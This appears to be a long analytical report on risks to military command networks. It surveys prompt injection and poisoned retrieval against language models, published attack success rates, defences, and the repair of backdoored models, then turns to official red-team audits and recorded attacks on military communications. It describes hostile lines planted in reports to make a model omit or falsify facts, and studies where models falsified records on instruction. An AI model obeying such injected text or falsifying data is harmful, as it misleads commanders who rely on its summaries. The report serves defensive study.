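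Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions for an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand people and affect every assistant that summarises it. In a command network, an attacker might add a line to a supply report instructing the model to leave a damaged bridge out of its summary. Every headquarters that received the report could then get the same faulty summary.

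Encryption and authentication would keep an outsider from adding that line to a friendly report, but some enemy text gets in legitimately. Maven's sources include intercepted communications, and a language model that summarises intercepts has to read what the enemy wrote. Captured documents and news reports raise the same problem.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the form of the message. A position report cannot carry an instruction if the software accepts only numbers, but a field for remarks can hold a whole paragraph. In *LivePI* (2026), a test of AI agents, injections through group chats worked on every model, while those through email worked in 2% to 20% of cases. This was partly because of how the agent software handled chat, which its designers could change.

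*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) warns that a single prompt injection in a federated system could affect other participants. This could happen if a unit used the model's manipulated answers as training data and then sent the resulting model changes to the server.

### False documents that a model retrieves

Language models often answer questions using retrieved documents. Retrieval software converts the question and each stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, ranks the documents by similarity to the question, and puts the top few into the model's input. Poisoned retrieval means planting a false document that will rank highly.

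If a model reads only the top five documents from a store of a million, one false document among those five makes up a fifth of its evidence. The attacker has to predict the question, but this is not hard for routine questions about the state of a road or the location of a unit. A false statement may be enough, even if the document contains no instruction.

Models may resist false statements less well than they resist instructions. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five language models to produce structured records from civilian industrial paperwork, such as maintenance notes and safety sheets. The researchers hid an attack either in the source document or at the end of the request. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (the paper gives its version as both 4.6 and 5) never followed commands to override its instructions, but it falsified information in 45% of trials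 when the attack told it to. OpenAI's older GPT-4o followed override commands in 30% of trials and falsified information in 100%.

Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to replace an incorrect figure looks like normal work. The same is true in a headquarters, where genuine corrections arrive all day. The researchers recommend checking several sources against one another, which helps only if the sources are independent.

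Attacks placed in the source document, the closest match to a corrupted report, succeeded in 57% of trials across all models and attack types. Three of the five models were small ones that anyone can download, and their results raised the average.

### Attack rates for models of 2026

Published success rates range from about 1% to 99%, largely because the tests differ in how many attempts and how much feedback the attacker gets.

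Attacks that people wrote in public competitions are at the low end of reported success rates. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single attempts because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for.

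The security firm Gray Swan turned attacks from such competitions into a standard test of the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. In September 2026 the figure was 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic put most other developers' models between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

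Even a low success rate can matter if the enemy can send many messages. At 0.1% per message, the rate measured for Fable 5.1 on a single attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, although that many strange messages might alert somebody.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes easier to resist over time, because developers train against known ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) let an attacker revise each injection up to 64 times in response to what the agent did. The original injections had worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks across seven agents. After revision, they worked on 31% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% for the other five.

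Google DeepMind researchers had AI models write the attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts between them. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target use a software tool unrelated to its task. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded.

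| Target | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Weaker attackers almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so the attacker's ability mattered a great deal. Switching off Google's defences outside the model raised the success rates, as did using harmless goals, which a model trained to refuse dangerous actions is less likely to refuse. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

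An enemy would rarely get 320 attempts at a real headquarters, or learn what the model had done after each one. However, the last three models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download them. A force that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't depend on an outside company, but an enemy who knows which model it uses can practice attacks on an exact copy.

All these experiments used civilian tasks, such as email, shopping, programming and factory paperwork. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes what governments want from language models in command, including combining intelligence in real time and recommending courses of action, but its benchmark measures legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. The civilian rates show that the weakness is common, but they do not measure how often a hostile message would change the plan a model recommends to a commander.

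### Defences against injected text

The simplest defence is to tell the model which text not to trust. One method, called spotlighting, marks outside material so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested it against attacks that tamper with the model's task instead of openly overriding it. Across four models, spotlighting changed the attacks' overall success rate by at most three percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate fell from 11.1% to 8.1%, and for Kimi K2.5 it barely changed.

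Other defences filter suspicious text before the model reads it, train the model to ignore injected instructions, or adjust its internal activity while it runs. *CounterSteer* (2026) compared these defences by testing them against an attacker who revised each attack over six rounds. The table shows average success rates for two open-weight models, with gaps where the comparison gives no result.

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
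|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 73% |
| PromptGuard-2, a filter | 53% | 67% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 17% | 36% |
| SecAlign, extra training | 16% | – |
| CounterSteer, adjustment of internal activity | 18% | 19% |

The best defences prevented about three quarters of the successful attacks, but on a third model, Llama 3.1, CounterSteer cut the attack success rate only from 38% to 31%. An owner would therefore have to test a defence on the model it is meant to protect.

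Designers can also restrict what the model can do, regardless of what it reads. Such access control protects records better than it protects advice. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 8% of cases when they tried to change something in an application, and in 41% when they only had to change the model's answer. A planning assistant without permission to edit tracks could still give an officer a false summary of them, so it matters how readily people accept such advice.

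Injected text can still influence a model that is limited to a list of approved actions. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that can only choose from a given list. Injected text seldom made it choose the attacker's action, but did shift the probabilities it assigned to its options. If a battle-management system used those probabilities to rank plans, a shift too small to change the first choice could still reorder the rest.

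### Repairing a corrupted model

When a false report is only in the live picture, deleting it and recalculating the track corrects the error. Deleting false records does not change a model that has already been trained on them. In the speed example, the dividing line stays at 270 metres per second until somebody retrains the classifier without the 25 false records. In a neural network, training spreads each record's influence over many weights, and there is no list of which record changed which weight.

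More training on clean data is the simplest repair, but it works slowly and unevenly. When Souly and colleagues continued training models that had the English-to-German backdoor, it gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The owner also has trouble knowing when to stop, because a model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests unless the testers happen to use the trigger. Machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing the influence of chosen records without full retraining, still requires the owner to know which records were false.

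It is safer to restore a version of the model saved before the first false record arrived and retrain it on clean data. The owner needs dated copies of the model, a list of the data that went into each, and the correct date of the intrusion. Provenance records help with the last two. If investigators date the intrusion too late, the restored version may have the same fault. The old version also lacks what the model has learned since, such as how to recognise a new enemy drone, so the force may have to fight with a less capable model while engineers retrain it.

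A server in a federated system cannot repair the model just by subtracting the captured unit's changes, because the honest units calculated their later changes from the corrupted model. The units have to repeat the training from the last uncorrupted version, and by then some may have lost their recordings. The NSA guidance says that corruption can pass to any model built on a corrupted one, so owners should record which models each one was built from. Owners also have to replace the copies on vehicles and tablets, some of which may be out of contact.

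Prompt injection and poisoned retrieval do not change a model's weights, and deleting the hostile text stops the model from reading it again. But the summaries and plans that the model wrote under the text's influence remain, and investigators have to find those too, along with any notes that an AI agent keeps for later tasks. If engineers have already trained a model on the false summaries, they have to repair that model as well.

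## Official tests and audits of military command networks

None of the experiments on language models used a working command network, but military testers and auditors do examine such networks. Most of their results are classified, and the published ones are usually brief verdicts with few numbers. These verdicts mostly cover the network's protections and rarely address the AI that depends on them.

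### The Army memo on NGC2

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. The memo leaked within a month, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* reports its main findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not checked for security. One of these had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Such counts usually come from automated scanners, which raise many false alarms, so many of the unassessed flaws may not be exploitable.

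Chiulli thought the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was so likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. He also criticised a rush to add capabilities without proper oversight, according to Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*. He said this created risks from insiders, outside attackers and data spillage, where classified data ends up somewhere it should not be.

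Spillage threatens only secrecy, and the open access is mainly a secrecy problem too. A supply clerk who can read every intelligence report might leak one, but cannot falsify it without permission to edit it, and the published parts of the memo do not make clear whether users could edit everything they could open. The missing log matters more for integrity, because without it investigators could not trace a false record to the account that had entered it. The unchecked software also threatens integrity, because an application can corrupt the data it passes to other applications even if every user behaves properly.

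Anduril replied that it had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development and that the memo was out of date. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That could be true even if Chiulli was right on every point, since he was assessing the combined system and the outside applications it hosted. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army and its supplier sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and mitigate them. Mitigation reduces a risk but may leave the flaw in place, so Garciga promised less than Collins's headline suggests. None of the quoted replies mentions a second assessment by anyone outside the project.

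The memo concerned an early prototype. Anduril had a version running in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the $100 million contract, and security reviews are meant to find faults at that stage. The memo is good evidence of what developers leave out when they hurry, but weak evidence about the system that units received a year later.

### NGC2 a year later

In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a week-long mock battle in the Mojave Desert during Project Convergence, an annual Army experiment. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before the Army accepts it. The Army has also turned away firms that could not meet its security requirements. GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that the Army is introducing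 attribute-based access control, which decides what to show each user based on facts about the user, the device and the data, such as the user's unit and clearance.

| Finding in the 2025 memo | What it threatens | Later change that the Army has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any user can open everything | Mainly secrecy | Attribute-based access control, still being introduced |
| No log of what users do | Integrity and secrecy | Tools that monitor applications, but no public detail on logs of users |
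| Unchecked outside software | Integrity and secrecy | Scans and reviews before admission, and continuous scanning afterwards |
| An intruder could stay undetected | Integrity and secrecy | Assessments by Army Cyber Command, with no published results |

During recent testing, the monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found. Even if it was a false alarm, the incident shows that the Army could now detect and stop at least some misbehaving software, which Chiulli had doubted. Such tools are less likely to detect an intruder who uses a valid account to enter plausible but false coordinates, because the software would be working normally.

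Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections, which is a failure of availability, not integrity. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. A whiteboard is slow to update, but nobody can alter it over the network, so soldiers could also use it to spot a false position on the screen.

The Army has also changed how soldiers log in. An earlier version made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Soldiers now log in once, and other security checks run in the background. People tend to bypass controls that are too awkward, so the change may improve security as well as comfort. However, it makes the background checks more important if the enemy captures a tablet while its owner is logged in.

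In the U.S. Army's announcement that NGC2 was ready to expand across the force, Maj. Gen. Ellis, the division's commander, called it "functional but not optimized". The announcement marked the end of a ten-month prototyping effort and included no security findings. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed whether NGC2 meets users' needs and whether the Army can expand it, but not how well it resists attack.

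The head of the formation responsible for fielding NGC2 told Ceder that the pace of that expansion depends on money (*Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026). Until the expansion is complete, units with NGC2 will have to exchange data with units that have older systems. That probably means more gateways, where an intruder could alter many reports at once.

### What red teams found inside the perimeter

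The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether military systems work in realistic conditions. Since 2003 its Cyber Assessment Program has paid red teams to attack military commands' networks during major exercises. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 chapter on the program, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, is now mainly of historical interest. It reports that perimeter defences were effective at most of the commands assessed, but that red teams generally succeeded once inside, harming the commands' missions.

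DOT&E added that a persistent enemy is very likely to get through any perimeter eventually. Red teams need time to show this, so some now stay on a network for months instead of the week or two of an exercise. One such operation in 2023 lasted about six months and used three teams in several parts of the world. Even so, several commands had become quicker to detect and respond to intruders and stopped more attacks before the red teams reached their goals.

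The 2023 report also describes radio attacks, in which the attacker puts malicious data into a transmission that the target's own antenna receives. Relatively simple attacks of this kind caused critical disruption to missions that year. A firewall between an office network and the internet does not stop them, because the signal enters through the antenna. DOT&E also warned of attacks on data buses, which carry data between the computers inside an aircraft, ship or vehicle.

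Disruption mainly means lost availability, but some of this work concerns the integrity of data. DOT&E had gathered two years of data on how attacks might affect the transponders that identify aircraft as friendly. It also developed ways to reproduce the effects safely on aircraft flying in exercises. If an attack changed a transponder's reply, the shared picture could show the wrong identity for an aircraft even if every radar located it correctly.

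DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025, during which the programme supported 72 assessment events. In nine of them, teams tested physical security by trying to get into military buildings, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would have let an intruder then attack the network. Other events examined transponders again, along with tactical and civil data links, but DOT&E gives no results for those events.

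DOT&E reported that red teams found it harder in 2025 to get into networks and stay there. Either better defences or weaker red teams could explain this. DOT&E also reported that the teams need more resources, and two years earlier it had reported that they had lost many of their experienced operators. In most exercises, commands also allow red teams only controlled, low-impact effects, because a real disruption would spoil the training. A team that could have altered the shared picture may therefore have had to stop at showing that it had access.

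The 2025 report also warns that cloud services let forces share far more data but concentrate the risks to several missions in the same infrastructure. This warning applies directly to shared data stores. Weaknesses in one place become more dangerous because systems and networks depend on one another. The programme wrote six reports on one such system, the Joint Fires Network, a priority for Indo-Pacific Command. These reports identified potential vulnerabilities while the network's developers could still fix them cheaply.

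Commands also had trouble passing on news of an attack. DOT&E found gaps in how ships report and classify cyber incidents, and in how the services share intelligence about them. If one headquarters finds a false record and tells nobody, others may keep using their copies. After the Navy put cyber-defence staff aboard ships and prepared responses in advance, crews reported more of the red teams' attacks.

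### Keys, certificates and the shared picture

Some of the most relevant findings in the 2025 report concern the services that supply keys and certificates. The US military gets many of its cryptographic keys from the Key Management Infrastructure, whose central sites the NSA operates. The infrastructure's products protect GPS, military satellites and the equipment that tells friend from foe, among other systems. In a test from October 2024 to January 2025, users could order, generate and transfer keys. Over-the-network keying also worked until an upgrade broke the connections. If administrators cannot send a new key over the network, a captured radio may stay useful to the enemy for longer.

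DOT&E rated the new release effective apart from that failure, but unsuitable because of problems with support, training and upkeep. Testers had not yet assessed how well it would resist a cyberattack.

Another service, the Public Key Infrastructure, issues certificates that prove the identity of people and devices. In earlier reports, DOT&E had found that the part serving devices would not survive an attack by a moderately capable enemy. The programme's managers mitigated all but one of the problems. The NSA then declared the whole system fully deployed in April 2025, although nobody had repeated the operational cyber test on the part serving devices. DOT&E has not publicly described the flaws, but a false device certificate could let a hostile computer pose as a trusted gateway, which would threaten data integrity.

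The Global Command and Control System – Joint combines data from many sensors and intelligence sources into one picture for American and allied commanders. It is the official system for commanding joint forces, so false data in it could spread widely. The agency that runs it planned two cyber tests for fiscal 2025. In one, testers would look for weaknesses with the owner's help, and in the other a red team would act as the enemy. The command chosen as the test site was unavailable, so the agency postponed both tests until the first half of 2026. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, had already raised the need for them in its two previous annual reports. Meanwhile, the agency sent two new versions of the software to users.

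The Army's new air-defence system connects Patriot and Sentinel radars with missile launchers through a common network. Testers began a full operational test in June 2025. Their plan included red-team attacks and a separate trial combining cyber and electronic warfare. The software that simulates enemy attacks was not good enough at first, which delayed the test and then DOT&E's verdict. The Army was waiting for the results before deciding whether to send the system to Europe and the Pacific.

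National missile defence is harder still to test, because it consists of many radars, satellites, command centres and interceptors. In fiscal 2025, testers ran cyber tests on one large radar together with the central command software, on a type of mobile radar, and on an early-warning radar in Britain. DOT&E staff observed only the first of these. DOT&E says nobody has yet rigorously tested the whole system against cyberattack in realistic conditions.

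Testing each part separately can miss the effects of false data. In a flight test in June 2025, the large radar tracked a target and reported it to the command software. The software passed the data to the interceptor system, which simulated a launch. A false report could follow the same route. A test of the radar alone might show that an intruder could create such a report, but not whether the other systems would reject it.

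The clearest public finding about false data in these entries concerns a medical picture that several commands use to see the state of units, supplies and hospitals. Without any enemy interference, it did not accurately display data from other systems. Users had to open those systems to get the right figures, and some forward units did not enter their data. DOT&E judged the software ineffective based on a November 2023 test, and the developers have since made several improvements. Testers could measure a picture's accuracy in the same way after a red team had altered the data.

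### Slow repairs and partial zero trust

Auditors check whether anyone fixes the kinds of weaknesses that red teams show an attacker could use. The inspector general's office of the US Department of War, as the government now calls it, summarised twelve of its own reports from the previous seven years (DoW OIG, 2026). The summary covers only scanning networks for known flaws and installing the updates that repair them. The reports made 41 recommendations on these tasks. By June 2026, the auditors had confirmed that officials had carried out 35, and the other six were still open.

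That is a fairly good record for individual recommendations, but the same problems recurred in different organisations. The Air Force did not always fix critical flaws. Contractors holding military data did not find and fix flaws in time, though their contracts required it. A defence agency offered staff mobile applications with known flaws. One of these flaws had been public since August 2020 and allowed an attacker to run malicious code in Android applications. One of the twelve audits, from 2020, examined security controls on the Global Command and Control System, whose cyber tests the agency later postponed.

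The auditors mostly describe the resulting danger as theft of data, interruption of service or unauthorised access. An unrepaired flaw can also let an intruder change records, but none of the examples in the summary involves altered data. They are evidence of how easily someone could get in and move around, and so are only indirect evidence about data integrity.

Zero trust should limit the harm from such flaws, but the Pentagon has only partly adopted it. In 2023 DOT&E saw better results where commands had adopted parts of it, including in some well-defended sections of their networks. It had not yet seen a complete version with continuous checks on users, finely divided networks, encryption and thorough auditing. It expected full adoption to take several more years and perhaps to require more training and automation than the Pentagon had planned.

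The Pentagon's 2022 zero trust strategy set a fiscal 2027 deadline for a basic level of protection across its networks. The 2025 test report still lists zero trust among the measures the department needs, along with better management of users' identities. The access rules that the Army is adding to NGC2 are part of this work. They would resolve Chiulli's complaint about who can see which data if administrators also use them to control who can change it.

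### Intrusion with the help of AI

DoW OIG also warns that AI makes delays in fixing software flaws more dangerous. Its summary cites an AI model that found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities during testing and created exploits for every major operating system and web browser. According to the auditors, attackers can now target a newly known flaw within hours, rather than the weeks it once took. An organisation that installs updates once a month would be exposed for most of that month.

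Software that carries out attacks by itself could also make repeated attempts affordable. If, hypothetically, each attempt cost $200 in computing and the network resisted 99 out of 100, an attacker would spend about $20,000 per success on average, provided that failed attempts alerted no one. A government could easily afford that, but defenders might notice the first few failures and stop the campaign.

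A command network is also harder to reach than an ordinary office network. Its most sensitive parts are usually cut off from the internet, so an attacker would first need a captured device, a radio link or an insider. The attacker would then have to understand the records well enough to make a false one believable.

### Tests of the AI itself

Only one of the 72 events in the 2025 test report was a special assessment of AI. The Cyber Assessment Program was developing methods and tools for attacking military AI in tests in 2023, and was still developing them in 2025. In October 2024 it took part in an event that pitted offensive AI tools against defensive ones. It also held three working groups on the methods testers would need. Several organisations, including Indo-Pacific Command, have asked for help assessing their AI in fiscal 2026.

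A separate project examined how headquarters staff use language models to summarise documents. The American commands responsible for defending North America wanted procedures that would save time without making the summaries less accurate. Such procedures are a useful precaution against ordinary errors, but the published description of the project does not mention documents with hostile instructions hidden in them.

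DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, intends its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to fill part of this gap. SABER aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions, combining physical tricks and adversarial attacks with cyber and electronic warfare. This would address RAND's objection that laboratory attacks often fail in the field. It would also cover attacks that reach the AI through the network, which RAND set aside. However, SABER concentrates on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, so its results may not apply directly to headquarters software that fuses reports or drafts plans.

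Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI, covering threats such as prompt injection and tampering with models. Section 1513 requires a security framework for firms that supply AI to the military, and the framework must address supply-chain risks including data poisoning. How much these rules improve security will depend on whether anyone tests for compliance, and the test office has been losing the staff to do so.

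### What the classified results leave unknown

DOT&E gives its detailed findings to the commands and programmes concerned in classified reports. This is reasonable, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an enemy, but the short public versions can be almost impossible to interpret. For example, DOT&E found that a new version of the Army's command-post software performed the same as the previous one against outsiders and "nearsiders", attackers who are physically close to a system but have no account on it. It did not publish how well the previous version had performed, so readers cannot tell how secure the new one is.

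Secrecy also affects the tests. In 2023 DOT&E reported that red teams could not fully imitate the most advanced enemies because intelligence about them was too highly classified. The forces being tested might therefore do worse against a real attack than they did in the tests. But some of the weaknesses described in public reports have probably been fixed, since commands almost always did better when red teams returned, and repairs are kept as secret as flaws.

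Other gaps arise because nobody carried out or observed a test. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), citing a GAO study, reports that DOT&E oversaw 173 programmes in May 2025 and then removed 90 of them from oversight after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Some of those programmes had ended or merged with others, so the actual loss of oversight was smaller. But the cuts did affect testing. In 2025, DOT&E lacked the staff to approve the final plan for one test of medical software or to send an observer.

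Most importantly for data corruption, the public accounts of red-team attacks do not distinguish altering records from stealing data or blocking a system, so a reported success could be any of the three. They also do not give how many false records a team planted, or what share of them operators noticed before acting on them.

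## Recorded attacks on military communications and command software

A wartime enemy is free of the limits that commanders place on red teams testing their networks. Public accounts of real attacks are also usually clearer than the test reports about whether the attacker read data, blocked a link, got into a system or changed what its users saw.

### Listening

In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from American Predator drones. The drones sent the video unencrypted, and the militants intercepted it with SkyGrabber, a $26 program normally used to download films and music from satellite internet traffic. American troops first found recordings on a captured Shiite fighter's laptop in late 2008, and more on other laptops in July 2009. Officials said that Iran backed the militants. The evidence is strong because the Americans had the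 laptops and admitted the problem. They had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. The militants could see the video from a drone, but nobody found signs that they had changed it or controlled the aircraft.

More recent eavesdroppers have often gained access through accounts and cameras instead of radio links. Militarnyi's *InformNapalm* describes an operation, disclosed in late February 2026, in which Ukrainian hackers broke into Russian soldiers' accounts and reached the systems that drone operators use to monitor flights. The hackers watched around the clock and passed what they saw to Ukrainian forces, but did not control the drones. They also had good reason not to alter the data, because changing even one feed might have led the Russians to notice and close the accounts.

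Militarnyi's *Cameras Hacked by Team OneFist in 2022 Helped Target Airplanes* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account of an earlier case, in which a hacker group followed a Russian military helicopter and found an unknown airbase in Crimea. Cameras the group had hacked helped target aircraft and air defences there.

For more than a year, soldiers of Russia's 143rd regiment posted assault plans and the access keys for drone video in a Telegram group that anyone could join, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian soldiers leak sensitive military data on Telegram, revealing losses* (2026). Russian hackers have also tricked Ukrainian soldiers into linking their messaging accounts to another device, which then receives copies of their messages. *Russia’s Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine’s Frontlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes this as theft of messages. On some messaging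 services, a linked device can also send messages in the owner's name, so an attacker could use the same trick to submit false reports.

In the most recent claim, from November 2026, a pro-Russian hacker called PalachPro told the Russian state agency RIA Novosti that they had broken into Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, and seen soldiers' personal details, unit positions and drone intelligence. Lenta.ru's *Хакер заявил о взломе военной системы ВСУ* (2026) repeats the claim, but there is no independent confirmation. PalachPro did not claim to have changed anything. The hacker also said that how much a user could see depended on rank, post and tasks, and that most foreigners had minimal access. If that is true, Delta had the kind of access control that the early NGC2 prototype lacked.

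### Blocking

The best-documented attack on military communications hit Viasat, an American company that sold satellite internet to Ukraine's armed forces and to homes and businesses across Europe. It began on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viasat reported that intruders entered through a badly configured remote-access device, moved to the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and sent tens of thousands of modems a command that overwrote part of their memory. The modems ran the command because it was a legitimate command from the operator's own management system.

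The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May, and security researchers published an analysis of the malware, so the evidence for the route and the attribution is good. The military effect is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first described a huge loss of communications, but later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the effect had been limited because the satellite link was a backup to landlines. In Germany, thousands of wind turbines lost their remote monitoring.

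The intruders changed data by overwriting the modems' memory, but they did so to disable the modems, not to deceive anyone, and customers noticed at once. The American cyberattacks of 2019 on Iranian missile-control systems also count as blocking, although Ahmad and colleagues rely on a newspaper report for these, which is weaker evidence than a technical analysis.

An enemy can also block access to data by bombing the computers that hold it. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds*, published in March 2026 during the Iran war, examines strikes on Amazon Web Services data centres. It argues that shared commercial clouds may become more plausible targets as they support military AI, even though civilians depend on the same buildings.

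### Getting in

In August 2023, security agencies from five countries described Infamous Chisel, malware that targeted Ukrainian soldiers' Android devices. They attributed it to Sandworm, a hacking group they had earlier linked to Russian military intelligence. According to CISA's *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report*, the American edition of their findings, the malware replaced a normal Android component and then started the original, so the device kept working as usual. It copied files about once a day, including data from Ukrainian military applications, and looked for new configuration files every ten minutes. Every two days it scanned the local network for other devices, which the agencies took as a clear sign that the intruders meant to reach those devices. It also let the intruders log in remotely.

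ITPro's *NCSC, SBU reveal overt Russian cyber campaign* describes the malware as only moderately sophisticated, and as a possible first step towards a wider compromise of Ukrainian military networks. Ukraine's security service said it had stopped the attempt. The evidence for the malware is strong because the agencies analysed copies of it. They describe it as a tool for theft, but it ran with full control of the device, which usually allows an intruder to edit files as well as copy them.

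An older claim about Ukrainian soldiers' phones has proved less reliable. In December 2016 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that Russian military hackers had hidden spyware in a copy of an Android app for artillery crews. A Ukrainian officer had written the original to cut the time to aim a D-30 howitzer from minutes to under 15 seconds. CrowdStrike suggested that the spyware had helped Russian forces find the guns, and cited an estimate that Ukraine had lost more than 80% of its D-30s.

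The International Institute for Strategic Studies, whose figures lay behind that estimate, said that CrowdStrike had misread them. In March 2017 CrowdStrike lowered the number to between 15% and 20%. Ukraine's defence ministry denied that the hack had caused such losses. A copy of the application containing spyware existed, but nobody has publicly shown that it led to any guns being destroyed. RUSI still states as fact that Russian intelligence altered an application in 2016 to locate artillery units. CrowdStrike described the theft of messages and rough locations but did not report false firing data.

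Attackers can also target military software through its suppliers. In late October 2026, unknown hackers attacked Quantum Systems, a German company whose drones Ukraine uses. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that they placed malicious software on the company's internal update server in an attempt to infect updates. Myronyshena's *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the attack. One altered file on an update server could reach many drones. If an intruder alters an update before the company signs it, the drones would accept it as genuine.

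Other break-ins reached only office systems. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Hackers Breach Internal Data of Russia’s Starlink-Like Gonets System* reports the theft of internal documents from a Russian satellite operator. The documents may help someone plan an attack on the operator's satellite links, but altering a message would take much more than having them.

### Changing what users see

The closest publicly known case to an attack on a battle-management system's data came in June 2026, when hackers broke into Glaz/Groza, the Russian targeting software for drones and artillery, and replaced part of its map data with Ukrainian flags and slogans. Users complained that they could not connect and that the images came back whenever they removed them. Militarnyi's *Hackers Breach Russian Glaz/Groza Combat Control System* adds that the software's administrators support users and distribute new versions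 through Telegram groups, which suggests fairly loose control over who gets the software and from where.

Костенко (2026), in *Хакери зламали російський застосунок для наведення цілей та управління військами*, gives the same account, but both articles rely on one online community, Where is Russia today, so the second does not independently confirm the first. If the account is right, the hackers gave up the chance to deceive users, because anyone who saw the flag would know not to trust the map. If they had shifted the map by 100 metres instead, a crew reading a target's coordinates from it might have fired 100 metres wide without knowing why. The hackers may have wanted publicity, or they may have lacked the access needed for a subtler change.

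In July 2025, hackers attacked Russian developers whose firmware converts commercial drones for military use. According to The Record, the developers said that the intruders had breached their distribution servers, briefly disabled systems and displayed fake messages on operators' terminals. They also said that the firmware itself was intact, but they would have had good reason to say so even if it had been compromised.

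The best public example of a false picture that looked real comes from a civilian network. Ships broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which has no authentication. In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa at night and sailing almost to the entrance of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Live webcams, whose video reached the public separately from AIS, showed both ships still at the quay in Odesa. Nobody has publicly proved who made the false tracks.

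False satellite navigation signals are far more common, and both sides in Ukraine use them to send drones off course. Like false radar echoes, they enter through the receiver's antenna, not the command network. But a vehicle that calculates its position from false signals may then send the wrong position to headquarters over the network in a correctly authenticated report.

The most famous story of false data in a military network is unconfirmed. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, and Syrian air defences did not stop them. That autumn *Aviation Week*, citing American industry sources and retired officers, reported that Israel had probably used technology like Suter. This American system reportedly enters air-defence networks through their antennas, shows the attacker what the radars see and inserts false targets. If so, the raid involved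 a successful false data injection against Syria's air picture. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018 and has never confirmed the method, and Syria has published no radar records. The magazine also reported that the Israelis had jammed and bombed a radar site near the Turkish border, which might be enough to explain why the air defences did not stop the aircraft.

### No public case of a misled military AI

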